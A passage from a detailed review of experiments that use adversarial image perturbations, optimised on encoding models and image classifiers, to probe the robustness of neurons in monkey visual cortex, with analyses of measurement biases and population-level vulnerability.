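Large encoding models can shorten the first two steps for a new animal, because the experimenter can reuse the core and fit only the readouts. A readout may be just a position in the picture and a weight for each feature. Walker's group used about 90 minutes of viewing to train a new core for every mouse. The shared core from Wang's group cut the recording time needed for a new mouse by almost four-fifths.

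At the pace of Gaziv's group, the 20,000 presentations used to fit the model take 100 minutes. If a shared core saved the same proportion of time in monkeys, they would take about 21 minutes. The time saved would allow almost 16,000 more presentations, enough to test about 390 more images 40 times each. An experimenter could then fit the model, attack it and test the results in one session, provided that the computation were fast enough.

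Recent models of monkey cortex show which neurons a closed-loop experiment could use. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) builds digital twins of V1 neurons by fine-tuning the first layer of a modern image classifier and fitting a readout for each neuron. It keeps only neurons for which the correlation between predicted and average recorded responses exceeds 0.4. In V1, 438 neurons (84% of those recorded) met this threshold, compared with 205 (52%) in V4. A loop limited to well-predicted neurons would therefore leave out almost half of the recorded V4 neurons, which might be more or less robust than the rest. Digital twins can also supply attacks that raise or lower a neuron's response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses them to synthesise the images that should excite a neuron most and those that should excite it least.

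A model that fits neural responses well may not work like the brain. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examines the internal activity of the mouse model from Wang's group and concludes that it processes stimuli differently from the mouse, making it only a "partial digital twin" in its dynamics.

Even a perfect core may not be enough if the readouts are fitted only to clean images. Gaziv and colleagues tested this in a simulation that used units of their own base network as an artificial monkey, which made the core correct by design. They fitted readouts to these units with as many images as ImageNet contains and then attacked the fitted model. The ratio of intended change to side effects was still five times lower in the artificial monkey than the model had predicted. More recordings with clean images are therefore unlikely to close this gap on their own, and the later steps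 of the loop are still needed for each new animal. The animal's responses to perturbed images could also help train the shared core, so that the search in the next animal starts with fewer of the same errors.

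## How easily are single recording sites in monkey cortex disturbed?

Guo and colleagues appear to be the only group to have run this loop with a strict limit on the size of changes to photographs and measured how much those changes can alter responses at sites in IT. Every site they tested responded to such small changes, though people could hardly detect the smallest ones. By their measure, the sites were slightly easier to disturb than units in robustified networks. They had not expected this, because earlier work had mostly examined how well IT neurons tolerate much larger changes, such as an object moving or growing.

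### One monkey, 21 sites, six days

The recordings came from two electrode arrays with 99 channels each, in the central and anterior parts of IT. The researchers modelled 21 sites, about a tenth of the 198 channels. The only animal mentioned in the methods is "a fixating monkey", so all the sites were apparently in one animal. Error bars across the sites therefore show variation within this monkey's brain and don't measure variation between monkeys.

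Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, followed by 100 milliseconds of grey. The encoding model had 20,000 training samples on the second of the six days and 100,000 on the last. Each refit adjusted the whole network as well as the readouts. To limit the number of weights, every readout combined one weight per feature with one weight per position in the image. For the layer the group used, this takes about 2,100 weights per site, compared with about 100,000 for a separate weight for every feature at every position.

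The measured effect at ε = 1 rose 2.7-fold, as described earlier, as the model gained these samples. Guo and colleagues took their main results from the last day, which had 882 photographs at each perturbation size (42 per site).

### An estimate that errs on the low side

Adversarial sensitivity, as defined earlier, is the average of the largest |r(x) − r(x + δ)| divided by σ, the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean images. Because noise inflates absolute values, Guo and colleagues used a signed average over the M images tested at a site:

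(1/M) × Σ sign[f(x) − f(x + δ)] × [r(x) − r(x + δ)]

The encoding model f supplies only the predicted direction of each change, and the size comes from the recorded responses r.

The signed average underestimates the size of the change whenever the model gets a direction wrong. Suppose every perturbation changes the response by five spikes and the model predicts the direction correctly for 80% of the images. The signed average is then 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5, or three spikes.

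The directions came from the previous day's model. A model refitted to the same day's recordings would have learned some of their noise, so its predictions would have matched that noise too often.

With this estimator, even very noisy recordings give a precise overall average. For the example site used earlier, which fires 20 spikes per presentation, showing each image twice leaves an error of about 4.5 spikes in the difference for a single photograph. Averaging over 882 photographs with similar noise reduces the error to about 0.15 spikes.

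The researchers used the root-mean-square change for the controls described earlier (random noise and a step towards another category). This is never smaller than the average absolute change, and noise in the recordings inflates it further. Because this calculation overstated the controls' effects, the larger effect of the optimised perturbations is more convincing.

### IT sites compared with artificial units

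For comparison, Guo and colleagues attacked units in the last layer before the output of three image classifiers: a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 made robust at ε = 3, and a wider ResNet-50 made robust at the same ε.

In the standard network, the attacks changed a unit's output by more than ten times its normal standard deviation on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive to perturbations of the same size, which fits the usual view that brains are much more robust than ordinary networks. But units in both robustified networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

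The response change grew significantly between ε = 1 and ε = 10 at every site, so this average was not produced by just a few unusually fragile sites. At the three sites where Guo and colleagues showed 100 images ten times each, the effect also grew significantly with ε for most individual photographs. They conclude that adversarial images for IT sites lie close to almost any starting image, as they do for artificial networks.

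In the viewing test described earlier, people trying to detect the smallest of these changes, at ε = 1, were right 51% of the time, which is close to chance. Inattention does not explain this score, because the same 50 people, recruited online, were right 97.4% of the time when the two images were entirely different photographs.

The result comes from people who saw the pictures briefly on their own screens, and someone who could study the two pictures side by side might do better at telling them apart. The researchers did not test whether the monkey could see the difference.

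### Overriding a site's preferred category

IT sites usually respond more strongly to some kinds of object than to others. Guo and colleagues used clean photographs to find which of the 1,000 ImageNet categories drew the strongest and weakest responses from each site. They then took photographs from the category with the weakest response and searched for perturbations that would raise the site's firing.

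Photographs perturbed at ε = 10 drove 17 sites to an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for clean photographs from the sites' most preferred categories. The perturbed photographs usually did not look like those categories. For example, one site that normally responded most to pressure gauges fired strongly to perturbed photographs of dogs.

The paper gives two figures for the perturbation needed to match the response to preferred images. The main text puts it slightly above ε = 2.5 "on average", while a figure caption gives 4.0 ± 1.6, and 2.5 for the sample site. Most likely, the main text describes the sample site, averaged over its images, and the caption describes the average across sites. This fits the paper's discussion, which presents 2.5 as how small an effective perturbation can be. The better figure for a typical site is therefore 4.0.

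A perturbation of ε = 4.0, if spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 2.6 of the 255 steps in an image file. It is about 3% of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) puts at roughly 130.

Guo and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on classifying neurons by the objects they respond to most. The pressure-gauge site still fires more to gauges than to dogs across ordinary photographs, which is a useful description of its responses to them. But it does not identify what in the picture drives the site, because a faint pattern that looks nothing like a gauge can make the site fire more.

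### Is the comparison with networks fair?

The researchers measured neurons and artificial units in different ways:

| | IT sites | Artificial units |
|---|---|---|
| System attacked | An encoding model of the sites | The network itself |
| Search | 100 steps from a random start | 250 steps per run, best of 100 runs |
| What responds | Several neurons near one electrode | One unit |
| Measured response | Noisy spike counts | Exact output |
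| Estimate | Change in the predicted direction | Largest absolute change |

The searches on the networks began with a limit of 2ε and then tightened it to ε, which helped avoid poor solutions. They also took shorter steps whenever progress stopped.

All this makes the attack on the networks stronger than the attack on the brain. Since the measured effect in IT is only a lower bound, the mismatch biases the comparison against the group's conclusion that robustified units are at least as robust as IT sites.

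A fairer test would attack artificial units the same way as neurons, by fitting an encoding model to a unit's responses, attacking that model and measuring the effect on the unit. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo made a related adjustment when they compared people with networks. Since nobody can run a white-box attack on a person, they also tested their images on a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start. Robustified units would probably look more robust under an encoding-model attack than they did under the white-box attack, which would widen their lead over the IT sites.

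Dividing by σ assumes that one standard deviation means the same thing for a neuron and an artificial unit, which is uncertain. An artificial unit whose output is 10 for 1% of photographs and 0 for the rest has a standard deviation of about 1, so switching it fully on counts as a change of ten standard deviations. A recording site whose responses are spread evenly between 0 and 10 has a standard deviation of 2.9, so driving it from 0 to 10 counts as only 3.5. Units near the output of a classifier often respond strongly to few images, while a site that sums several neurons tends to respond more evenly. This difference may explain part of the tenfold gap between the standard network and IT.

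Noise also increases a neuron's measured spread. If the example site has a true standard deviation of six spikes and each photograph appears twice, the measured value is about 6.8, which makes the site look about 12% less sensitive than it is.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* applies a similar measure to models of human brain scans, and rescaling the responses did not significantly change its results. This is only slightly reassuring, because its models all predicted the same voxels, whereas a neuron and an artificial unit may have different response distributions.

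Recording several neurons at once has a less obvious effect. Suppose a site adds up k equally sensitive neurons, whose responses to clean images have a correlation of ρ between any two neurons and whose gradients have an average cosine of c. For small perturbations, the site's normalised sensitivity divided by that of a single neuron is

√[(1 + (k − 1)c) / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)]

With five neurons, ρ = 0.3 and c = 0, the ratio is 0.67, so the site looks a third less sensitive than the neurons in it. If the gradients are as similar as the responses, the ratio is 1. Nobody has measured c for neighbouring IT neurons. The 14 encoding models described earlier made similar predictions for clean images but had nearly perpendicular gradients, so neighbouring neurons with similar responses could also have nearly perpendicular gradients. In that case, single neurons would be more sensitive than the experiment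 suggests.

The choice of network layer could shift the comparison the other way. Guo and colleagues took their artificial units from the layer just before the output, which averages each feature over 49 positions in the picture. Their screening had found that an earlier layer, from a network trained at ε = 2, resembled IT most closely. Averaging over positions can hide sensitivity, just as adding up neurons can, so units in the earlier layer might be more sensitive than the IT sites. On the other hand, many IT neurons respond to an object in a wide range of positions, which is a reason to prefer the averaged units.

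Some artificial units may also have no counterpart in the brain. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, reversed the usual test by trying to predict network units from recordings of monkey IT. Even networks that predicted about half the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Between two monkeys, neurons predicted each other about equally well in both directions. An average over a whole network layer therefore mixes units that resemble IT neurons with units that do not. Comparing only the shared units would be more informative, and the gap between IT and the robustified networks could shrink, grow or reverse.

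Because of these problems, the small difference between IT sites and robustified units carries little weight. The experiment gives much stronger evidence that the sites in this monkey were not far more robust than the units, although most researchers would have expected them to be. The conference programme lists the paper as *Adversarially trained neural representations are already as robust as biological neural representations*, but in the proceedings Guo and colleagues changed "are already" to "may already be", which suits the evidence better.

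### Tests in other animals

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated the sensitivity measurements at fixed values of ε in another monkey. Two later experiments tested whether small, model-designed changes to photographs can control IT sites in other animals.

Gaziv and colleagues come from the same laboratory as Guo's group and used the same kind of base network. In one test, they tried to raise the firing of three of seven recording sites, one at a time, starting from 50 photographs and showing each image about 45 times. Firing at the three sites rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. The first site normally fired between 54 and 294 spikes per second and reached an average of 514. The third reached 152, near the top of its usual range of 27 to 164.

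These changes are large, and the researchers describe the perturbations as nearly imperceptible. But their search limited the side effects on other sites rather than the size of the perturbation, so the results cannot be compared directly with those of Guo's group.

Gaziv and colleagues also found in preliminary work that lowering a site's firing was harder than raising it. Similarly, Guo's group found that searching for an increase in an artificial unit's output usually produced a larger change than searching for a decrease. One likely reason is that neither firing rates nor these units' outputs can fall below zero.

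Independent evidence comes from Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Harvard, who recorded from face-selective regions of IT in two macaques for *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*. They used the responses to 800 photographs to fit two encoding models, one based on a standard ResNet-50 and the other on a robustified version. The two models predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

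The researchers then chose the five most reliable sites in each monkey. For each site and model, they altered ten photographs in 11 graded steps, from a version that should suppress the site to one that should excite it, and showed the results to the monkey the next day. They scored each model by the correlation between the intended steps and the recorded firing:

| Model behind the images | First monkey | Second monkey |
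|---|---|---|
| Robustified ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

Prince and colleagues also made images for which the two models predicted opposite responses. Only the robustified model's predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

This confirms, in different animals and a different laboratory, that a robustified network can find changes to a photograph that steer IT sites. It does not establish how small those changes can be, because a correlation shows only that firing rose and fell in the intended order. The correlation could be high even if a site's firing changed only slightly, or if the images changed a great deal. *Parametric neural control differentiates top neural network models of primate visual cortex*, the 2026 experiment that Reznik and colleagues cite, extends this work and comes from the same group.

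The missing experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers would repeat the measurement in several monkeys at ε = 1, 2.5, 5 and 10, use two base networks for the attacks, and report how the effect grows with each day of refitting. They would also need to choose the sites before seeing how well the attacks work on them.

### Fragile sites, stable perception

Guo and colleagues present their result as an apparent paradox, because primates seem to see objects reliably despite small disturbances, but the neurons that support this ability are easily disturbed. Mineault and colleagues rely on the first half of the paradox when they write that primates "are not sensitive to adversarial examples". That may be true of perception, but the recordings show that single sites in IT are sensitive to them.

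The researchers suggest two explanations for why perception seems more robust than single IT sites. Perception may be less robust than it seems, because nobody had searched for the right images with a good enough model. Or the brain may correct the error, either across the population of IT neurons or in an area that receives their signals. To test the first explanation, they proposed searching for images that change what people report, just as they had searched for images that change a site's firing. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo later ran a version of this test and found that images designed with robustified networks could change people's reports, although mostly with larger perturbations than those that disturb an IT site.

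Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. In their view, the result seems paradoxical only if IT represents object categories sparsely, with a few neurons representing each category. Disturbing one of those neurons should then change what the animal sees. If the monkey still saw a dog, as they assume it did, the recordings are evidence against such a sparse code.

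They also argue more generally that robust units are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. Suppose a later brain area adds the responses of two neurons. A perturbation that raises one by five spikes and lowers the other by five leaves the sum unchanged, although both neurons are fragile. If the area instead adds 100 independent neurons, and a perturbation raises each by only 0.2 standard deviations, the sum rises by 20 single-neuron standard deviations. The sum's own standard deviation is only 10, so the error is large even though each neuron is robust.

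The general point is correct, and it limits what the recordings can show about perception. Lonnqvist and colleagues are less convincing when they attribute the sparse-code premise to Guo's group. Guo and colleagues write that the field no longer regards IT neurons as pure category detectors, and use their own results to argue against that idea. The puzzle they raise requires only the weaker assumption that large changes in IT responses usually matter for perception. A distributed code helps explain why a change at one site might not matter, but not how later areas are unaffected by a response that exceeds the site's normal range.

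Lonnqvist and colleagues still call the findings from these recordings "exceptionally important" because they expose a weakness in the common practice of judging artificial networks by their similarity to small samples of neurons. If many neurons share the information about an object, a few dozen may capture too little of it to show whether a network works like the brain. The researchers recommend larger recordings and more tests based on behaviour.

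Gaziv and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both positions. They suggest the neural code is degenerate, meaning that many different patterns of activity in IT can correspond to nearly the same perception. A perturbation could then greatly change a site's response without changing what the animal sees. They base this on how faint their perturbations looked, not on a test of what the monkeys perceived.

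Guo's group did not test whether the monkey was fooled either, so Lonnqvist and colleagues had to assume that it was not. A direct test would train a monkey to report the object in each picture while the electrodes record. If the animal still reported "dog" when the perturbation pushed the site's response to a dog picture past its response to gauges, the site's fragility would be harmless, at least for that task. But each perturbation in the original experiment targeted a single site, and IT has roughly ten million neurons, by the estimate of Gaziv and colleagues. A correct report would therefore not show that the animal could tolerate a disturbance aimed at many neurons at once.

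## Can a small image change push a whole population of neurons?

Gaziv and colleagues made chosen groups of about ten IT recording sites fire more, using photographs that looked almost unaltered. Nobody knows whether an equally faint change could shift the far larger number of neurons that probably contribute to recognising an object. That depends on how sensitive each neuron is and whether the neurons are sensitive to the same changes in the image.

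### Aiming at a pattern of activity

The group ran six experiments in three macaques. In each experiment, they fitted an encoding model to about ten sites on one day and tested perturbed versions of new photographs (typically 50) the next day. The model's noise-corrected accuracy on photographs held back from the fitting averaged between 0.65 and 0.79.

Each perturbation had a target pattern, such as "raise sites A and B equally and leave the others alone". Gaziv and colleagues split Δ, the list of response changes at all n sites, into a part along the target pattern u (scaled to length 1, as before) and a remainder:

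intended change = Δ · u

side effect = ‖Δ − (Δ · u)u‖ / √(n − 1)

Suppose that site A rises by 3, site B by 1 and an untargeted site C by 2, while seven other sites stay the same. The target pattern has the value 0.71 at A and B and 0 elsewhere, so the intended change is 0.71 × (3 + 1), or 2.8. The remaining change is +1 at A, −1 at B and +2 at C, which has a length of 2.4. Dividing by √9, for the nine remaining dimensions, gives a side effect of 0.8. This is a typical size per dimension, so it doesn't grow merely because the experiment has more sites.

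One unit is one standard deviation of the population's normal responses along the direction of the push. If two sites have a correlation of 0.8, ordinary photographs often raise both sites' responses together but rarely raise one and lower the other. A push of 2.7 units therefore takes about a third as much change in firing in the rare direction as in the common one. For the recordings, Gaziv and colleagues estimated the normal responses from about 50 photographs, which is few for measuring correlations among ten sites. But their conclusions hardly changed when they scaled each site separately and ignored the correlations.

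### What the recordings showed

One experiment targeted single sites and produced the rises of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations reported earlier. In the four experiments that targeted patterns across several sites, the intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move a photograph with an average response past more than 99% of ordinary photographs in the target direction.

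The intended change was about 2.6 times the side effect, but this ratio overstates how precise the control was because, with ten sites, the formula divides the total side effect by three. An intended change of 2.7 therefore came with a total side effect of about 3.1, so the population's activity changed more in unintended directions than in the intended one. This is a serious flaw for controlling neurons, but it matters much less for measuring how far a faint image change can disturb the population, because the side effects are disturbances too.

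The side effects pointed in different directions for different photographs. When Gaziv and colleagues averaged the changes over photographs before measuring the side effects, much of them cancelled and the ratio rose to 4.9. They suggest that a brain area that combines signals from IT over one or two seconds, long enough for five to ten glances, would receive a cleaner version of the target pattern, but nobody recorded from such an area.

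The researchers drew their targets from the 637 patterns in which responses rise equally at one to five of ten sites. Some patterns were much easier to produce than others. The model generally ranked the tested patterns in the right order, but it overestimated how much the real neurons' responses would change and underestimated the side effects. The search allowed side effects of 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations, but the measured side effects were about 1.0.

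The model rated most of the tested patterns easy, so 2.7 is probably too high for a typical pattern, though an adversary would choose the easy ones. The 637 patterns also leave out every case in which activity should rise at some sites and fall at others, and such patterns might most easily mislead a brain area that compares groups of IT neurons.

Gaziv and colleagues list three possible reasons for the gap between the model and the neurons: each animal's visual system may have peculiarities that no single base network captures, the base network may be a poor model of any monkey's visual system, or the readouts may be wrong. Their simulated monkey, described earlier, shows that the readouts alone can cause a large gap, but not how much the other two contribute.

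### The missing perturbation size

The search did not limit the size of these perturbations, so their ε is unknown. It typically took 5,000 steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had that length in pixel space, 50 is a loose upper bound on ε.

Calling the perturbations "nearly imperceptible" only slightly narrows down their size, because the altered tennis ball mentioned earlier looked almost identical to the original at ε = 24.3. The perturbations may have been as small as those Guo's group used, or several times larger.

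The researchers tested only in the model whether simpler image changes would have the same effect. They tried seven standard Photoshop enhancement effects, which mostly produced much smaller intended changes and larger side effects. They also searched for one fixed pattern that could be added to every photograph. The more similar they required the perturbations to be across photographs, the weaker the predicted effect became, until it vanished. According to the model, the image changes that shift an IT population's responses differ from one photograph to the next, as the measured gradients of some retinal cells did.

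### A test closer to natural viewing

Laboratory images appear in random order with grey gaps between them, whereas an animal looking around freely moves its eyes over a single scene several times a second. For the sixth experiment, Gaziv and colleagues photographed 12 everyday scenes with a smartphone and cut eight non-overlapping crops from each, as if the eye had landed on a different place each time. Each crop stayed on the screen for about 180 milliseconds, with a 20-millisecond gap before the next, so a scene lasted 1.6 seconds. The monkey kept its gaze on a dot throughout.

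The target was the letters "MIT", drawn as a grid of active and inactive sites. The whole grid would have needed 91 sites, but the researchers had six suitable ones, so they produced the letters one column at a time, as 11 separate patterns. They could recognise the letters in the recorded responses after averaging over all 96 crops, each presented 25 times. The typical intended change was 2.9 standard deviations, not significantly different from the 3.2 in the usual laboratory presentation.

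Rapid changes of view therefore do not seem to protect these sites. But the researchers could compute each perturbation in advance because they already knew every crop. If the animal could move its eyes freely, they would have to predict where it would look next or compute the perturbation within a fraction of a second.

### When a population resists what its neurons do not

The intended change Δ · u is also the change in the response of a downstream neuron that sums the IT sites with the weights in u. The experiments therefore show that faint perturbations can greatly change a weighted sum of about ten sites. Lonnqvist and colleagues showed with two examples that the sum can be stable even when the individual neurons are fragile, and unstable even when they are robust. Whether the sum is stable in a large population depends on the neurons' gradients.

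Take N neurons, each of which fires on average d more spikes for a dog than for a cat. (For a neuron that prefers cats, reverse the sign of its response.) A later area adds them up with equal weights:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / √N

With these weights, noise that is independent across neurons is as large in R as in a single neuron. But the difference between dogs and cats in R is N × d / √N, or d√N, which grows with the population. This is the usual reason to expect a large population to be more reliable than a single neuron.

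Now let each neuron's gradient with respect to the image have length g. A perturbation of size ε, optimised for one neuron, changes that neuron by εg. The worst perturbation for R points along the sum of all the gradients and changes R by

ε × ‖g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N‖ / √N

If the gradients are at right angles, their sum has length g√N and the worst disturbance to R is εg, the same as for one neuron, while the separation between dogs and cats grows by a factor of √N. If the gradients all point the same way, their sum has length gN and the worst disturbance is εg√N. This disturbance grows by the same factor as the separation, so the population is as easy to fool as one neuron.

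Most cases lie in between. If c is the average cosine of the angle between two neurons' gradients, the worst change is

εg × √(1 + (N − 1)c)

For 100 neurons, the separation is 10d, and the boundary between the two categories lies halfway, at a distance of 5d. Suppose the perturbation size is such that the worst perturbation for a single neuron changes its response by its full dog–cat difference, so that εg = d. If the neurons' gradients are at right angles, the worst perturbation for the population moves R by only d, and the response to a typical dog stays on the dog side of the boundary. Each neuron's response changes by only d/10, because the perturbation is divided among 100 unrelated directions. If the gradients are identical, R moves by 10d, to the average response to cats. The response to a typical dog crosses the boundary once c exceeds about 0.24.

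The table shows how far the worst perturbation moves R, as a fraction of the dog–cat separation, again with εg = d. A shift above 0.5 moves a typical image across the boundary.

| Average cosine c | 10 neurons | 100 neurons | 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As N grows, the share levels off at √c, so even a small overlap gives the population a minimum vulnerability that adding neurons cannot lower. IT has about ten million neurons and the image has only 150,528 values, so the gradients cannot all be at right angles to one another. Their average cosine could still be close to zero if positive and negative overlaps cancel.

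Random noise imposes a similar limit. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* discusses earlier work by Moreno-Bote and colleagues on noise that many neurons share and that mimics the effect of a real change in the stimulus. If I₀ is the information the neurons would carry without this shared noise, they actually carry

I = I₀ / (1 + κI₀)

where κ is the strength of the shared noise. The information can never exceed 1/κ. With κ = 0.01, a small group with I₀ = 10 loses 9% of its information, which would be hard to notice, while a large one with I₀ = 1,000 loses 91%. In mouse V1, *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* indeed finds that information about the direction of a moving stimulus grows more slowly than the number of neurons, because their noise is correlated. It extrapolates that tens of thousands of neurons carry 95% of the information,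 far fewer than V1 contains.

However, shared noise and shared gradients are separate properties, so neurons could have independent noise and still respond to the same adversarial perturbation. The mouse result is a reason to take small overlaps seriously, but it does not measure c.

### What the derivation leaves out

Real readouts need not weight all neurons equally. If four of the 100 neurons have all the weight, the separation grows by a factor of two instead of ten, and most of the protection disappears. Artificial networks can be vulnerable in this way. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Suri and Evans (2020) looked for neurons whose output strongly affects a classifier's answer. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, attacking just one such neuron found adversarial images nearly as effectively as attacking the full model. Unequal weights can also help, because a brain that had learned which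 changes disturb many neurons at once could weight the neurons so that those changes cancel out.

The derivation is also linear. It uses the gradients at the clean image, which may change direction as the image changes. Engineers encountered the same problem with ensembles, groups of classifiers that vote on an answer, where each classifier corresponds to a neuron here. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) trains the members to have less similar gradients and reports better resistance to transferred attacks. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) scores how misaligned the gradients are and finds that the score correlates with robustness. But *TRS* (2021) shows that gradients at right angles are not enough to prevent a perturbation from transferring between members. The members must also be smooth, meaning that their gradients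 change slowly as the image changes. For neurons, an overlap measured at ε = 1 may therefore be a poor guide to what happens at ε = 10.

### Why the existing recordings do not settle it

An experiment needs to measure the overlap between the neurons' gradients, summarised here by c. Attacking a single site measures only εg, or a lower bound on it, and this number is the same whether or not other neurons share the site's gradient. Guo's result that IT sites are fragile is therefore compatible with every row of the table.

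The cross-effects would be more informative. If a perturbation designed for site A changes site A's response by one standard deviation and site B's by 0.1 standard deviations, the two gradients have a cosine of about 0.1, provided the sites are equally sensitive and the model found A's true gradient. Guo and colleagues refitted their model to the responses of all 21 sites to the perturbed images, so their recordings should contain these cross-effects. The published results cover only the site each perturbation targeted.

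The recordings by Gaziv's group rule out identical gradients, the last row of the table, for the sites they tested. If all the gradients had been identical, no perturbation could have raised one site's response by several standard deviations without raising the others about as much. The large differences between easy and hard patterns also suggest that the sites' gradients partly overlap, although differences in sensitivity between sites could produce them too.

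We can't estimate c from these experiments because the search penalised side effects. The penalty steered it away from image changes that several sites share, so the side effects that remained do not show how much the sites share. For the test with single-site targets, the researchers also somewhat favoured sites whose responses were less correlated. And because ε was not fixed, we can't compare the push on a group with the push on a single site. At equal ε, the pooled response of five sites should move √5 (about 2.2) times as far as one site if their gradients are identical, and no further than one site if their gradients are at right angles.

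Even a well-designed experiment with ten sites would not answer the main question. In the table, an overlap of 0.01 raises the vulnerability of ten neurons only from 0.32 to 0.33, but it raises that of 10,000 neurons tenfold. Such an overlap is also hard to detect directly. At the example site used earlier, where one standard deviation is six spikes, a cross-effect of 0.01 is 0.06 spikes, and detecting it would take about 87,000 presentations of each image. Pooling over many photographs and pairs of sites could make detection feasible, but ten neighbouring contacts chosen for their reliability may not represent IT.

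A fitted model could supply gradients for as many neurons as anyone has recorded, but there is evidence that those gradients would be wrong. The overlap between neurons' gradients affects the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, introduced earlier with the retina. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) uses the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues to find the image changes that a model should detect most and least easily. For 100 equally sensitive neurons with independent noise and a cosine of 0.1 between every pair of gradients, the largest eigenvalue is about 12 times each of the other 99. If the gradients were at right angles, all 100 eigenvalues would be equal.

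Azeglio, Laquitaine and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information*, computed this matrix for models of macaque V1 and V4, using the 50 most reliable neurons from each area in the dataset by Papale's group. Their Inception-based model's predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.75 and 0.71, and a model based on ResNet-50 did about as well. The leading eigenvectors looked like fine noise. The choice of network affected them more than the neurons did, since two networks fitted to the same brain area gave less similar eigenvectors than one network fitted to each area.

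A simpler model, with a 12-parameter front end, gave eigenvectors that looked like edges, but its correlations with the responses fell to 0.20 and 0.13. Azeglio and colleagues propose a different matrix that also takes larger image changes into account and gives more weight to those that occur in natural images. Its eigenvectors agreed well between the two networks and differed between V1 and V4. This matrix better describes what the neurons normally encode, but it is less useful for finding their worst case, because an adversarial perturbation can lie along the unnatural directions to which it gives little weight.

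*Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) gives a method for computing the pair of image changes on which a set of models differ most. Showing an animal those changes would test the models' gradients directly. An experimenter could measure the overlap by holding ε fixed, attacking the pooled response of larger and larger groups of neurons, and checking whether the effect stays level or grows with √N.

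## How does visual cortex respond to images built to fool artificial networks?

Guo et al. and Gaziv et al. optimised their perturbations on models of the neurons they recorded. Perturbations meant to fool an image classifier are instead optimised to change the classifier's label, so showing them to an animal or a person tests whether their effect transfers to the brain. Only three groups appear to have recorded the brain's response to such images, one in monkeys and two in people. In the monkeys, perturbations optimised on a set of standard networks hardly moved the activity of face-selective neurons towards the wrong category. Perturbations of the same size optimised on a model of the neurons sometimes did move it. The two human studies used brain scans, and their designs leave largely open how human visual cortex responds to these images.

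### Turning one category into another

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) recorded from face patches in two macaques, small regions of IT where neurons respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. The heavily revised 2022 version covers three changes of category: human faces altered to look like monkey faces, monkey faces altered to look like human faces, and brown noise (a random pattern dominated by coarse blotches) altered to look like a human face.

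The researchers compared several ways of altering the images:

- **Blending** moves every pixel part of the way towards the most similar of 250 pictures from the target category. In an "aligned" variant, the researchers first shifted, rotated or scaled that picture to fit better.
- **Translation** uses CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert pictures from one category into another without matched pairs. The researchers blended each original towards its converted version.
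- **The network attack** optimises the image on 14 classifiers at once, after further training to recognise human and monkey faces.
- **The neuron-model attack** optimises the image on an encoding model of 22 face-patch neurons in one of the monkeys. In its main form, it tries to reproduce the neurons' average response to the target category.

Each method produced images at ten perturbation sizes, with a mean squared error (MSE) between 200 and 800 on the 0–255 scale. For these greyscale images, that corresponds to ε = 12 to 25. Storing the same images in colour would give each pixel three equal values and raise the range to ε = 22 to 43, which is fairer to compare with experiments on colour photographs.

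These are large changes. Replacing one of the human faces with the most similar monkey face produces an MSE of about 3,210, and blending the two equally produces a quarter of that, about 800. At the largest size of change, a plain blend is therefore roughly half monkey face.

To find out which category the neurons' activity resembled, Yuan and colleagues trained support vector machines on the responses to clean faces. These simple classifiers look for a boundary between two sets of points, and they assigned about 98% of held-out clean faces to the correct species. A method's success rate is the share of its altered images that the classifiers assigned to the target category. The table gives the rates at the largest size for two of the three directions.

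| Method | Human face to monkey face | Noise to human face |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | 10% | 87% |
| Aligned blending | 16% | 91% |
| Translation | 21% | 76% |
| Neuron-model attack (main form) | 19% | 81% |
| Network attack | No effect | 0.6% |
| Best control | 16% | 16% |

In the human-to-monkey direction, every method succeeded less than a quarter of the time. The best control added the translation method's pixel changes upside down. Its success rate of 16% was not significantly lower than that of any targeted method, so translation's 21% is weak evidence that the neurons responded to the intended features. The researchers suspect that the flipped changes still contained parts of a monkey face that the neurons respond to. The other controls, including noise, blur and flipped versions of the neuron-model images, reached 4% at most. The neuron-model attack's result is therefore more convincing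 than translation's, even though its success rate was slightly lower.

Turning noise into a face was much easier, but blending worked best. Yuan and colleagues estimate that aligned blending would succeed half the time at an MSE of 470, and blending halfway to the most similar face takes an MSE of 460. A face blended halfway into noise still looks like a face, so the neurons probably responded correctly to a face that was really in the picture.

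### Why the monkey-to-human result has no clear meaning

Aligned blending also seemed to turn monkey faces into human ones, with a 69% success rate. However, many monkey faces that the researchers had only degraded, without a target category, also counted as human. The classifiers were still about 98% accurate on clean faces in the same sessions, so the neurons did distinguish the two species.

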